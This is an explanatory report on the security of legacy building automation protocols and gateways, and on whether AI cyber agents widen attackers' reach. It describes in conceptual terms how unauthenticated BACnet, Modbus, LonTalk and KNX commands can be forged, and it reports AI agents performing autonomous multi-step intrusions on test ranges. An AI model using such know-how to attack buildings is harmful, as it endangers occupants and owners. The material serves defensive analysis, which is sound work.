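# Older building automation protocols and AI-enabled cyberattacks

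## How building automation works and what the argument about AI claims

A building automation system is the controllers, sensors, software and networks that run a building's heating, cooling, lighting, door access and similar services. Many exchange data over BACnet, LonWorks or Modbus, communication standards introduced between 1979 and 1995. Their designers assumed a closed network. A standard still in use after this assumption stops being true is a legacy protocol. Owners have since connected building systems to office networks and the internet, and AI systems have become able to carry out long computer intrusions by themselves. Some argue that these two developments allow attackers to reach more buildings.

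The argument mainly concerns large buildings. Most American commercial buildings over 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres) have some form of automation for heating and cooling, according to *Challenges and Opportunities to Secure Buildings from Cyber Threats*, a study for the US Department of Energy by Reeve, Gourisetti and colleagues (2020). Nearly 90 percent of commercial buildings are smaller than 25,000 square feet, and many of those have none.

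### An air-handling unit, from sensor to contractor

An air-handling unit is a large metal cabinet, often on a roof or in a plant room, in which a fan drives air over heating and cooling coils and into the ducts that serve the offices. ASHRAE's *Fundamentals of Control*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, uses a loop that controls air temperature as its basic example. A sensor in the duct measures the temperature of the air leaving the unit and sends the controller an electrical signal that varies with the temperature in a known way. The controller compares the reading with the set point, the temperature the operator wants, and signals a valve to let more or less steam through the heating coil. The air warms or cools, the reading changes, and the controller repeats the comparison.

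Most heating and ventilation loops work well with what engineers call proportional-integral control. The controller computes its output V as

V = V₀ + Kₚe + Kᵢ∫e dθ

where e is the error (the gap between set point and reading), θ is time, V₀ is a fixed offset, and Kₚ and Kᵢ are constants that a technician tunes to the equipment. Suppose the set point is 18 °C and the air leaves at 16 °C. The second term opens the valve in proportion to the two-degree gap. The third term grows for as long as the gap lasts, so the valve keeps opening until the gap closes. If somebody raises the set point to 25 °C, the error jumps and the controller responds just as it would to a sudden cold spell. Nothing in the formula depends on who chose the set point.

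Separate limit devices protect the equipment and the people near it. ASHRAE describes high-temperature limits that stop a warm-air heating system at 125 to 150 °F (roughly 52 to 66 °C), and low-temperature limits that stop the unit at about 35 °F (2 °C), before water freezes in the coils. Smoke detectors in the ducts can also shut down the associated equipment. Some limit devices reset themselves when the condition clears, and others need a person to reset them.

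The loop is only the lowest part of the system. The Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), an online reference for the building trades, divides a typical control network into three levels. Field-level controllers control particular rooms, floors and devices. System-level controllers run major equipment such as the air-handling unit, manage the field controllers below them and store their data. The management level, at the top, gives operators a view of the whole building. In the office example, a supervisory controller coordinates the air-handling unit with the thermostats and with the dampers that admit air to each zone. If a meeting room is too warm, its controller opens the damper, and the air-handling unit must supply more air.

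Controllers exchange digital messages that carry temperatures, valve positions, set points, and commands to start or stop a fan. Much of this traffic moves slowly, at less than one megabit per second, over a dedicated cable called a field bus. According to ACHR News' *A Transformative Innovative Approach to Building Automation Systems*, the usual arrangement for many years was to put the workstations, servers and a few building-level controllers on an ordinary computer network and the remaining controllers on a field bus. Manufacturers now also sell air-handling controllers that connect directly to the computer network.

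The equipment in a building may use several protocols. The air-handling unit may use BACnet, the most widely used open protocol for building automation, while the electricity meter uses Modbus, a simpler industrial protocol common in meters, pumps and chillers. An older floor may run on LonWorks, a control network platform from Echelon whose devices communicate using the LonTalk protocol. A gateway is a device or server that translates between such protocols and presents several building systems through one interface. ASHRAE's *Guideline 13-2024* (2024), which gives model wording for building owners' contracts, defines a gateway as a two-way translator. It can therefore carry instructions to the equipment as well as readings from it.

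At the operator's workstation the air-handling unit appears as a diagram with live values, next to lists of alarms, graphs of past temperatures and the timetable on which the fan starts each morning. ASHRAE sorts the communication in such a system into five tasks:

- data exchange, which includes the readings and set points already described
- alarms and other events
- schedules
- trends, the stored histories of selected values
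- management of the network itself

Operators use the same connections to watch the equipment and to change what it does. But the unit can keep running without the workstation. According to WBDG, system-level controllers can operate alone if they lose contact with the management level.

The maintenance contractor is last in the chain and may be in another city. Some contractors log in through the owner's network. Others, as Reeve and colleagues describe, fit the equipment with a cellular gateway, a small device with its own mobile-phone connection. The gateway sends data straight to the contractor's or manufacturer's online service for monitoring and fault diagnosis, and the owner may have no record of the device. Gateways are popular because they let the contractor avoid the slow, costly process of meeting the customer's security requirements, and because many smaller buildings offer no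 other connection.

### How operational technology differs from information technology

Computers that monitor or control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to information technology (IT), which handles data. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, classifies building automation as OT, alongside factory controls and transport systems. Many of the usual remedies for insecure computers are poorly suited to OT.

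Building automation equipment, a type of operational technology (OT), usually lasts much longer than IT equipment. NIST puts the typical life of an IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, and some OT systems run for more than 20. By then the manufacturer may have stopped issuing security updates, and the hardware may lack the memory or processing power for encryption or even password protection. Reeve and colleagues found it "not uncommon" for large buildings to have 20-year-old controls that were partly digital and partly operated by compressed air.

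Reeve and colleagues judged the risk to those very old controls relatively low, since many have no network connection and few people understand them. They rated newer systems as riskier because most use open protocols such as BACnet without encryption and let any device on the network discover the others and read or write their values. A controller installed last year can still use a legacy protocol, so the age of a building's equipment is a poor guide to whether it has this weakness.

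Downtime is also more disruptive in OT. An IT department can often restart a server at short notice, but NIST advises that OT staff often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and that both the manufacturer and the user need to test an update before anyone installs it. This guidance mainly concerns continuous industrial processes, and an office can do without ventilation for an hour more easily than a refinery can do without its controls. Reeve and colleagues acknowledge that the industry regards most building systems as non-critical, but add that a failure could still be exceptionally expensive.

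Errors in OT also affect more than data, because a wrong command to a boiler or a door lock physically changes the state of the building. NIST therefore puts human safety first in OT and rejects any security measure that impairs it. Reeve and colleagues warn that even security testing, if aggressive, might set off sprinklers or permanently disable a controller.

Buildings are also hard to secure for reasons that heavy industry only partly shares. When Reeve and colleagues wrote, building owners faced no general cybersecurity mandate, and responsibility was split among manufacturers, installers, maintenance firms and operators. The IT staff who understand network security are often not responsible for the air-handling unit, and the facilities staff who are may not know how its network is laid out.

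### Attack surface, and three terms that public debate runs together

NIST's glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the air-handling unit, those points include the workstation, the gateway, the contractor's cellular device and the field-bus cable above the ceiling tiles. *On Building Automation Systems and Attacks*, a 2024 survey by Morales-Gonzalez, Harper and colleagues, divides the components open to attack into hardware, firmware (the low-level program inside a device), software, the network and stored data. A point can be part of the attack surface even if an attack there would fail or would not give control of anything important.

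News reports and policy statements often use "exposed", "accessible" and "vulnerable" interchangeably to describe building systems. Three narrower terms distinguish the situations these words can describe.

A system is exposed if it answers connections from the public internet. In *Turning Off the (Information) Flow*, the internet-scanning company Censys describes finding nearly 400 exposed control screens for American water facilities in October 2024. Of these, 264 let a visitor see the state of the plant but not change it, at least through the screen. Another 95 showed nothing without a login.

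A system is reachable if a network path connects it to a place where the attacker already is. For example, an air-handling controller may have no internet connection of its own but be on a network connected to office computers. A scan of the internet would not find the controller, but an intruder who had taken over one of those computers might be able to send it messages. Reachability depends on the attacker's position, so it can change when an employee opens a malicious attachment.

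A system is controllable if it is reachable and open to commands that change what the equipment does. Anyone with a web browser could control the remaining 40 of the Censys screens, because they offered full control without a password. *Internet-Exposed HMIs Pose Cybersecurity Risks to Water and Wastewater Systems*, a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency, warns that intruders can use unprotected screens like these to make changes and potentially disrupt treatment.

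In that one case, nearly 400 systems were exposed but a stranger could operate only 40 of them, so counting exposed systems overstated the problem about tenfold. In a building, a count of exposed devices can also understate the problem, because it leaves out every controller that an intruder could reach through the office network.

### AI cyber agents and cyber ranges

An AI cyber agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run programs and read their output. Given a goal, it plans and carries out a hacking task over many steps, using the result of each step to decide what to try next, with little or no human direction. By contrast, a person who asks a chatbot how a protocol works still has to carry out the hacking themselves.

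Researchers test these agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or testing attack and defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an agent a task on a range, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leaves it to work on its own. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of the institute's ranges, one imitating a corporate network, which takes 32 steps to complete, and one imitating an industrial control system, which takes seven.

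Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that these exercises test what a model can do after it has gained initial access to the target network. A score on a range is therefore evidence about systems that are already reachable, but provides little evidence about how an agent would find a way in from outside.

### The argument in five premises

The case for concern draws on writing about building controls and on newer research into AI. It has five premises:

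1. Devices that use the older protocols carry out commands from anyone who can send them messages.
2. Gateways have joined building systems that used to be separate, both to each other and to office networks.
3. Outsiders can reach many of these systems.
4. Control over these systems can cause real harm.
5. AI agents can find and operate them with less expertise and time than people need.

The conclusion usually drawn is that AI widens what attackers can reach.

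Only the fifth premise concerns AI. The first four describe buildings, and specialists were stating versions of them before capable AI agents existed. In 2020, Reeve and colleagues described protocols with little or no security and links between systems that could serve as back doors. NIST repeated the point about links in 2026, telling building owners that connecting building automation networks to corporate systems and the cloud significantly raises the risk of attack.

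Any one of the premises could be false on its own, and each would weaken the argument differently. If the first were false, an intruder who reached a controller would still need a password or key to operate it. If the second were false, an intruder in the office network could go no further. If the third were false, attackers would need to be inside the building or have an accomplice there. If the fourth were false, the conclusion might be true but matter little. If the fifth were false, buildings would be just as insecure, but AI would not be part of the explanation.

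The word "reach" in the conclusion also needs care, because under NIST's definition the attack surface belongs to the building, and an AI agent run by an outsider adds no cable, gateway or login page to it. The fifth premise would instead change how many people can use the existing points of attack and how many buildings each person has time to try.

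## Why the older protocols obey any sender

Whether devices that use the older protocols really obey any sender, as the first premise holds, depends on how each protocol protects its messages. Three protections matter:

- authentication, or proof of identity, which lets a device check who sent a message
- integrity, which lets it detect that someone altered the message on the way
- confidentiality, or secrecy, which stops others on the network from reading the message

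Older building automation protocols obey any sender mainly because they don't authenticate messages. A controller that cannot tell the operator's workstation from an intruder's laptop has no basis for rejecting the intruder's commands. Without integrity protection, an intruder can also change a genuine command. Encryption does less to prevent unwanted commands, but without it an intruder can read the traffic to learn which devices are present and what they control.

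Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of Cyber-Physical Security for Building Automation Systems*, drew on more than 110 publications and concluded that BACnet, LonWorks, Modbus and KNX, a protocol common in European buildings, all lack strong authentication and encryption. But their protection varies. Granzer, Kastner and colleagues (2006), in *Security in Networked Building Automation Systems*, compared all of them except Modbus and found that some protections existed but were optional or covered only certain messages. The table combines both sets of findings and describes the original protocols, not the later protected versions.

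| Protocol | How it represents data | Proof of identity | Protection against alteration | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Numbered registers | None | None | None |
| LonTalk | Network variables | Optional, sender only | Optional | None |
| BACnet | Objects with properties | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| KNX | Values sent to groups of devices | Passwords, for configuration only | None | None |

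### Modbus

The American manufacturer Modicon introduced Modbus in 1979 for its programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment according to a stored program. Modbus organizes a device's data into numbered slots called registers. A pump might hold its current speed in one register and its target speed in another. A controller reads the pump's speed by requesting the first register and changes it by writing a new number to the second. The protocol does not record what any register means, so the installer has to look this up in the manufacturer's documentation.

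Modbus defines only the messages and leaves the choice of wiring open, according to the survey of seven building protocols in *On Building Automation System Security* by Morales-Gonzalez, Harper and colleagues. Modbus can run over simple serial cables, and a later variant runs over ordinary computer networks.

Li and colleagues found that the network variant of Modbus has no cryptographic protection. A pump may refuse a request for a register that does not exist or that nobody can write to, but it does so regardless of who sent the request. The claim that older protocols obey any sender is therefore almost exactly true of Modbus.

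### LonTalk

Echelon designed LonWorks and LonTalk to give building automation a common language when most systems were proprietary and isolated. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues date LonWorks to 1988, while the security company Claroty says LonTalk was developed in the early 1990s. LonTalk runs over twisted-pair cable, power lines and radio, among other media. Many older devices rely on a dedicated chip called the Neuron, which handles both communication and control logic. The Neuron line reached its official end of life in 2025, but LonTalk continues in software, including a version for IP networks.

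LonTalk devices share data through network variables. Each variable holds one value, such as a temperature or a fan speed, and has a standard type so that equipment from different manufacturers interprets it the same way. A device sends values through output variables and receives them through input variables.

Claroty illustrates this with a heating controller and a building management server. The controller publishes the room temperature, 22.5 °C, through an output variable. The server receives it through a matching input variable and can show it to the operator. Commands travel the same way in the opposite direction. If the operator wants the room at 25 °C, the server publishes 25 through an output variable for the set point, and the controller receives it as an input. The room is now 2.5 degrees below the set point, so the controller starts to heat it.

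In its ordinary form this exchange contains no proof that the 25 came from the server. LonTalk does offer such proof, but only for messages whose sender asks for it. Granzer and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The sender marks its message as one that needs authentication.
2. The receiver replies with a random number.
3. The sender computes a short code from the message, the random number and a secret key that both devices hold, and sends back the code.
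4. The receiver does the same computation and accepts the message only if the codes match.

The code depends on the content of the message, so an altered set point would fail the check. Replaying a recording of an earlier exchange would also fail, because the random number is new each time. Li and colleagues state that LonWorks provides no integrity checks, which is true of ordinary messages but not of those sent with this option.

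LonTalk's optional authentication has several weaknesses. It does not verify the receiver's identity, and it does not work for messages broadcast to every device. Devices that communicate with each other must share one key, so an attacker who compromises one device can get the key for the rest. The key is also short by modern standards, and messages are not encrypted. LonTalk devices therefore obey any sender if the installer left authentication off, and they are only weakly protected if the installer turned it on.

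### BACnet

An ASHRAE committee developed BACnet to let equipment from competing manufacturers work together. According to *A Protocol for the Planet*, a history published for the standard's thirtieth anniversary, the committee first met in 1987 under H. Michael Newman and took eight years to agree on a text. BACnet can run over several kinds of network, including a slow field bus, Ethernet and even LonTalk. ASHRAE added a version for internet-type networks in 1999.

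A BACnet device appears to other devices as a collection of objects, each with properties. An air-handling unit might have one object for its supply air temperature, with properties for the object's name, current value and units, and another for the fan's schedule. Other devices read these properties and give commands by changing them. Brandstetter and Reisinger, in *(in)security in building automation*, note that every BACnet device must answer requests to read a property but that many other functions are optional. A simple sensor may therefore report its reading to anyone who requests it but accept no commands.

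BACnet's written standard specified the best security of the four protocols. It offered authentication, integrity and secrecy through encryption, with a central server that distributed keys. Granzer and colleagues judged this design more advanced than those of LonTalk and KNX, although its encryption method was already obsolete and the standard did not specify how devices should get their first keys.

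Few buildings ever benefited from the standard's security features. Holmberg (2003), in *BACnet Wide Area Network Security Threat Assessment*, a report for NIST, found no available implementation of them eight years after the standard appeared. Researchers also found flaws in the scheme itself, and ASHRAE drew up a replacement. Granzer and Kastner (2010), in *Security Analysis of Open Building Automation Systems*, considered the replacement a solid base for securing buildings. But Peacock, Johnstone and Valli (2017), in *Security Issues with BACnet Value Handling*, reported that manufacturers rarely implemented the security in the standard.

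*Machine Learning Based Network Vulnerability Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things* (2019) reports that industrial operators almost never used BACnet's encryption, partly because they needed new equipment to work with the devices they already had. It also cites the delay that encryption adds to controls that respond within milliseconds. Delay is a weaker reason in buildings, where Granzer and Kastner found that timing requirements are usually loose. The limited memory and processing power of many building devices was another obstacle.

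A typical BACnet installation therefore behaves much like a Modbus one. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) still lists client devices' ability to issue commands and change values as an inherent vulnerability of the protocol.

### KNX

An association of European manufacturers created KNX in 1999 as the successor to the European Installation Bus (EIB), a system for controlling lights, blinds and heating. KNX can run over its own twisted-pair cable, mains wiring, radio or Ethernet. According to Brandstetter and Reisinger, more than 300 manufacturers support it.

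KNX sends readings and commands to groups of devices, a method called group communication. When someone presses a wall switch, it sends the value "on" to a group, and every lamp in the group turns on. A thermostat can share its temperature reading in the same way.

The original protocol's passwords control only who may configure a device. Granzer and colleagues found that group communication has no protection. Someone without the password might be unable to reprogram a lamp but still able to switch it off. The passwords also travel across the network unencrypted, so anyone who can read the traffic during maintenance can learn them.

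When KNX moved onto internet-type networks, its specification added some security guidelines. Granzer and Kastner report that these relied on isolating the network and on obscurity, including the hope that attackers would lack the necessary expertise. They rejected obscurity because it gives temporary protection at best. If the fifth premise is true, capable AI agents would also weaken obscurity more directly than any other safeguard.

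### How widely buildings use each protocol

Published figures for BACnet's market share range from about 60 to 77 percent, and Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues use the lower figure. The figures differ mostly because they come from successive surveys by one market research firm, BSRIA. *Research Study Indicates BACnet Global Market Share over 60%* (2018), published by the trade association BACnet International, announced the results of an early survey. The association's president gave the exact figure as 64 percent in an interview with Sinclair, in *BACnet Market Adoption Report*. By January 2023 the share had reached 77 percent, according to BACnet International's *BACnet Market Adoption* (2023). The association promotes the protocol, so it has an interest in the result, but BSRIA conducted the surveys.

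BSRIA's 77 percent figure covers only the links between controllers and from controllers to gateways and routers. It excludes the lower-level links to meters, pumps and sensors, where Modbus is common, so a building whose controllers all use BACnet can still contain dozens of Modbus devices. The figure is also a market share, which does not show what is installed in older buildings. Claroty notes that BACnet has replaced LonTalk in many systems but that LonTalk remains common where replacing everything would cost too much.

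All four protocols leave ordinary commands unprotected by default, so the first premise depends little on their exact shares. The shares matter more to anyone planning a fix, because fixing BACnet alone would leave out much of the equipment at the lowest level.

### Design weaknesses and implementation flaws

The missing identity check is a weakness in the design of the standard, so every device that follows the standard has it, and no manufacturer can remove it with a software update alone. If one manufacturer's controllers required proof of identity, they would reject messages from older thermostats that cannot supply it. The remedy is a new version of the protocol on both devices, or a barrier elsewhere in the network.

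An implementation flaw is a mistake in a particular product, such as a bug that makes a controller crash when it receives an unexpected value. The manufacturer can fix it with an update, known as a patch.

Vulnerability databases do not always separate flaws in a protocol from flaws in a product. Vulners' *EUVD-2026-13861*, an online copy of a vulnerability record, describes a single building management product that inherits BACnet's lack of authentication and adds no check of its own. Someone who reads only the product's name could conclude that a rival product would be safer, when the rival may well have inherited the same weakness.

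*BACnet or “BADnet”?* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), presented at the academic security conference NDSS, is the largest recent study of implementation flaws in these protocols. It began with a gap in the standards. Many parts of a BACnet message have room for more values than the standard uses, and the standard often does not specify what a device should do with the unused ones. If a manufacturer forgets to check for them, the device may crash or behave unpredictably.

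To find such mistakes, Zhang and colleagues used fuzzing, in which a program sends a device many unusual messages and watches how it responds. They treated each device as a black box because manufacturers restrict access to the firmware. They used a language model to help extract the structure of messages from the standard, and checked all its output by hand. The model correctly identified the parts with unused values about 96 percent of the time. All the tests took place in a laboratory.

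The 20 devices came from nine manufacturers; 15 used BACnet and five used KNX. The researchers found 26 previously unknown flaws, 18 in the BACnet devices and eight in the KNX ones. Some only stopped a device from responding, but others had wider effects. One disabled a router that connected two parts of a network, and another made a device pass an intruder's messages to the equipment behind it. One flaw crashed management software even in a system that used BACnet Secure Connect, the encrypted version from 2019.

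Manufacturers confirmed 24 of the 26 flaws, and nine received entries in CVE, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Siemens and Honeywell also invited the researchers to join their recognition programmes for people who report flaws. These responses don't show how many building owners have installed a fix, and updates to operational technology are often slow.

The study also found problems that product patches cannot fully solve. ASHRAE confirmed a flaw in how the BACnet protocol itself makes devices on a shared field-bus cable take turns transmitting, which allows one device to shut out the others. It referred the flaw to the BACnet committee for discussion at a meeting in spring 2025. Patches can only partly solve the problem of the unused values. A manufacturer can add the missing check to its own product, but the next manufacturer to read the same incomplete text may repeat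 the mistake. All five KNX devices had passed the official certification tests, which check only the values that the standard defines.

Twenty devices are too few to estimate how common such flaws are across the industry, and the method can miss other kinds of mistake, as the researchers acknowledge. Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond unused values. *An In-Depth Study of Smart Building Systems* (Gardois, 2025) reports an automated analysis of 56 firmware files for building devices from four manufacturers, which found an average of 1,570 known vulnerabilities per file. Such counts include flaws in software components that an attacker may have no way to use, so the figure is better evidence of outdated software than of how many ways an attacker could get in. *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation*, by Marek, Oberli and colleagues, describes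 a hackathon in a realistic Swiss test installation, where participants also found critical flaws.

An intruder can change a set point without exploiting any of these 26 flaws, so patching them all would not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues point out that BACnet requires a secure network and is not designed to protect a device from someone already on it. Earlier research had shown that such a person can control devices with normal commands.

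### Whether isolation was a reasonable protection

The historical evidence mostly supports the view that a closed network was a sensible protection when engineers wrote the protocols. According to Li and colleagues, BACnet's designers did not make security a priority because building systems had no outside connections and installers usually laid the wiring without the accessible sockets that office networks have. An attacker generally had to enter the building and find the cable, and someone who had got that far could often turn off the equipment by hand.

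As late as 2003, Holmberg wrote that most building control systems were "secure due to isolation" and that physical security remained the biggest concern. He also thought a typical system had little to attract a hacker, since it held no financial or personal data and its computers had little storage or processing power. Encrypting every temperature reading in such a building would have added cost for little benefit.

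But Holmberg also found systems that were not isolated. Some controllers had modems that served as back doors, and owners with several buildings were increasingly linking them, often across the public internet. By 2010 Granzer and Kastner judged isolation inadequate for modern systems, because wireless networks and public buildings make it impossible to keep everyone away from the network. Zhang and colleagues add that field-bus wiring often runs behind panels in semi-public places such as hotel rooms.

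So the designers made a reasonable choice for the buildings they knew, but this does not weaken the first premise. If isolation was the protection, the devices had none of their own, and their safety depends on whether the network is still closed, which is the subject of the second and third premises.

### Whether a missing identity check is dangerous

Another objection is that equipment can accept commands from anyone and still be fairly harmless. A stranger who sets an office to 25 °C makes some people uncomfortable and wastes some energy. Li and colleagues list discomfort, excessive energy use and unexpected downtime as the possible consequences of attacks on building systems. An air-handling unit also has separate limit devices, which remain in place whatever set point the controller receives.

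Serious harm is usually harder to cause. In *Assessing the BACnet Control System Vulnerability*, the industrial security company Dragos considered whether an attacker could overheat computers by using a flaw in one BACnet controller. It concluded that the attacker would have to keep up the attack, which gives staff a chance to notice. When Holmberg wrote, fire systems were further protected because they ran on their own wiring, parallel to the heating and ventilation controls, and connected to those controls only at the highest level to report their status.

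A missing identity check lets any sender give commands, but that alone does not establish danger, because what a command can do depends on the equipment. Even harmless equipment can be costly to lose, however. Granzer and colleagues argued that an attack on the lighting across a whole company could do as much economic damage as an attack on its website.

The range of equipment has also grown. ASHRAE added BACnet objects for life safety in 2001, for access doors in 2007 and for lifts and escalators in 2016, all before it introduced Secure Connect. Holmberg records that the BACnet committee formed a security working group in early 2001 because of concerns over who could control the life-safety objects.

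## How gateways joined separate building systems

The second premise is that gateways have joined separate building systems to each other and to office networks. This trend is more than 20 years old. In *Enemies at the Gate*, Holmberg (2003) described an industry already moving from isolated controls to systems that shared an IT network with business applications and connected to off-site business partners.

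The risk from a connection depends on what the gateway can do. A gateway that only copies meter readings into a report is far less useful to an intruder than one that can start and stop fans.

### What a gateway does

A gateway maps points from one protocol to another. A point is a single value in a building system, such as a temperature reading or a fan command. Suppose a pump uses Modbus and the operator's workstation uses BACnet. The installer looks up which register holds the pump's target speed and enters that register in the gateway's settings, with a name and a unit. The gateway then presents the target speed to the workstation as a BACnet object. If the operator changes the value from 60 to 80 percent, the gateway translates the change and writes it to the pump's register. The pump receives an ordinary Modbus message and cannot check who was at the workstation.

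Gateways can also link devices to each other without an operator. EnOcean's *SmartServer 101*, the manual for the SmartServer gateway, explains that installers can connect points on devices that use different protocols. A LonWorks occupancy sensor could then switch on a Modbus fan. Loytec's *LGATE-952*, a product page for a similar device, advertises that the device creates such connections automatically to reduce engineering time and cost. An installer who accepts all of these connections may give the gateway control over equipment that nobody needs to operate from elsewhere.

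Translation between protocols can also remove protection. The Loytec gateway supports both Modbus and BACnet Secure Connect, the encrypted version of BACnet. A workstation could authenticate to the gateway over Secure Connect, but the gateway would still send the pump an unprotected Modbus command. The gateway is then the only device between the workstation and the pump that can reject an unauthorized sender.

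Many gateways also store information. The SmartServer has a built-in scheduler, data logger and alarm generator, so it may hold the timetable for fans and lights. Anyone who can edit that timetable can change when the equipment runs without sending it further commands.

Some gateways also store passwords for other systems. According to a support page from Innon, a distributor of building controls, installations of the Niagara software platform store passwords for databases and other Niagara installations, encrypted under a system passphrase. This lets the systems exchange data without a person logging in each time, but it makes the gateway more valuable to an intruder. CISA's *EnOcean SmartServer* (2023) warned that an older SmartServer stored login details in readable form, which could give an attacker unauthorized access.

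Most current gateways offer a web or cloud interface. The SmartServer's web server can read and change points, and EnOcean sells a console that manages many SmartServers from a local or cloud server. Loytec's gateway can send data to cloud services and let them operate part of the system. For example, a room-booking calendar could set the heating schedule. An intruder who took over a console for several buildings might be able to affect all of them.

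Some gateways are much simpler. Siemens makes one that only translates between KNX and BACnet and handles up to 250 KNX points. Its web server and KNX network interface are off until an installer turns them on. The SmartServer can handle up to 1,000 devices and 20,000 points, according to EnOcean's *SmartServer IoT*, so an intruder who controlled it could affect much more equipment than one who controlled the Siemens gateway.

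### Why owners buy gateways

Large buildings accumulate equipment from many manufacturers, and replacing all of it is expensive. A gateway lets an owner keep the old LonWorks equipment on one floor and still see it on the same screen as a new BACnet air-handling unit. EnOcean markets the SmartServer as an alternative to a collection of separate products and custom software. Gateways can also join systems across a group of buildings. Bedrock, the largest commercial property firm in downtown Detroit, used Niagara to bring its building automation systems into a central database, according to Tridium, which develops the platform.

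Owners also commonly connect building systems for energy reporting. Claroty says they use the data to track energy use, reduce utility costs and meet some regulatory standards for environmental controls and sustainability. Tridium offers a service that measures each tenant's utility use and produces invoices. The programme for the platform's 2026 conference also included energy management and reporting requirements, according to *Niagara Summit 2026 Highlights* (2026).

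These uses need only readings, so an owner who just wants an energy report could use a read-only gateway. But the gateways on sale can usually send commands too, and the owner gets that ability without needing it.

Remote maintenance is different because a technician often has to change settings to fix a fault. Loytec's gateway supports encrypted remote connections and can use a mobile network. Such access lets one technician look after many buildings, which appeals to owners who are short of staff. In Eco News' *Honeywell Technologies unveils new EBI, fire and life safety and security innovations* (2026), Juan Picon, head of Honeywell's building automation business, says owners must manage increasingly complex buildings, "often with fewer skilled resources".

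Owners are unlikely to go back to fully separate systems, because disconnecting a gateway would mean giving up the reports, savings and remote support they bought it for.

### Niagara and the gateways from EnOcean and Loytec

Niagara is a software platform that connects equipment from different manufacturers and translates its data into a common form. Tridium, a Honeywell company, has developed it for almost three decades. It runs on servers and dedicated controllers. One such controller, the JACE 9000, combines control, supervision, data logging, alarms and scheduling. Tridium advertises that it can send live displays to a web browser over the internet.

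Tridium, which sells Niagara, reports more than one million instances of the software in hundreds of thousands of projects worldwide. This is the company's own count, and a large building can have several instances, but the figure still shows that joining building systems is a normal commercial practice.

Other manufacturers also build products on Niagara, so a flaw in the platform can affect several brands. Siemens sells one such product, and the executive panel at the 2026 conference included people from Siemens, Johnson Controls, Distech and KMC Controls. According to an archived advisory on CISA's website, every known version of Niagara AX was vulnerable. Niagara AX was an earlier generation of the platform that could integrate heating, lighting, security and telecommunications. Tridium produced a patch, and the researchers who had reported the flaws confirmed that it worked.

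In a less severe case in 2025, the security company Nozomi Networks reported 13 flaws in Niagara. The company warned, according to Facilities Dive, that an intruder could use them to alter building processes or move into other systems on the owner's network. But an attacker could fully exploit the flaws only if someone had turned off encryption for a particular device, which triggers a warning on Niagara's security dashboard. The attacker also needed to have access to the same network already. Tridium issued patches and urged owners to install them.

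The SmartServer and Loytec's universal gateways are physical devices small enough to mount in an electrical cabinet. The SmartServer descends from Echelon's products, which EnOcean acquired, and supports LonWorks, BACnet and Modbus. Loytec's gateways support those three protocols and KNX. Mitchell (2026), in *Claroty flags IP flaws in building management systems*, reports that Australian airports, hospitals and data centres use Loytec equipment. These gateways do much of what Niagara does, but each manufacturer controls its device's hardware and software.

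A building with one of these products has not necessarily joined all its systems. Loytec's gateway has two network ports, which the installer can connect to each other so that traffic passes freely between them. The installer can also keep the ports on separate networks, with encrypted connections on the outer network, the older protocols on the inner one, and a firewall to control what passes between them. Loytec describes the inner network as "insecure". Sales figures do not show which setup installers chose.

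Siemens advertises building management systems that "unify" heating, lighting, energy, fire safety and security, but a shared display does not necessarily let one system command another. An operator may see a fire alarm on the same screen as the air-handling unit without being able to silence it from there.

The evidence supports the second premise well as a description of what the industry sells and what many owners do. The premise is less certain for any particular building. Published evidence does not show what share of gateways can send commands to all the equipment they serve, or what share connect to office networks, so an owner has to check both for their own building.

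### LonTalk over IP

LonTalk is one building protocol that no longer runs only on closed networks. Under the CEA-852 standard, LonTalk messages can travel over networks that use the Internet Protocol (IP), the addressing system of office networks and the internet. Two LonWorks installations at opposite ends of a campus can then communicate over the network that already connects the buildings.

CEA-852 also adds functions the original protocol lacked. Devices can register with one another and receive their configuration over the network, and manufacturers can define extra commands to manage their own gateways. Claroty points out that these gateways often serve several protocols, so changing one gateway's configuration may affect the whole building management network.

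The standard includes an optional check that lets a gateway detect forged or altered messages. Claroty examined internet-exposed LonTalk gateways from EnOcean and Loytec and found that a large portion either had no protection or used the check with its default key. A default key gives little protection because it is the same on every device whose owner has not changed it. BACnet's early security features were also part of its standard but rarely used in buildings.

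Claroty did not publish an exact share, and exposed gateways may belong to owners who are less careful than average, so the finding cannot show how common weak settings are on gateways behind a firewall. (The next section covers how many gateways are exposed.) Claroty also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells security products for this kind of equipment. But other researchers can check its central observation because it concerns settings on devices that anyone can reach.

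Mitchell reports that Claroty also found weaknesses in the standard's design, some of which could let an attacker disrupt service. Its researchers tested EnOcean and Loytec devices and showed that an attacker who controlled a gateway could also control the other systems it served, including those that used BACnet and Modbus. The company said this is "not only a LonTalk problem" and that an attacker could manipulate the "entire building-management ecosystem".

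The word "entire" is accurate only for some buildings. A compromised gateway gives an attacker whatever access the gateway had. If it can command the heating but only read the electricity meters, the attacker can change the heating but only see the meter readings. Equipment with no connection to the gateway is unaffected, and separate limit devices still work. But the tests support the narrower claim that an old protocol on one floor can put newer equipment elsewhere at risk. An owner who has moved most of a building to BACnet may regard the remaining LonWorks devices as unimportant, even though they share a gateway with everything else.

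### The SmartServer flaws and their fixes

Claroty's work on the SmartServer also uncovered implementation flaws, which a manufacturer can fix. Kovacs describes two in *EnOcean SmartServer Flaws Expose Buildings to Remote Hacking*, the more serious of which could let a remote attacker take complete control of the device.

On February 19, CISA (2026) announced an advisory on the SmartServer. The agency's industrial control team also filed a public record of the more serious flaw, and the European vulnerability database GCVE (2026) reproduces that record. The record recommends updating to SmartServer 4.6 Update 2 or later and refers owners to EnOcean's guide for securing the device.

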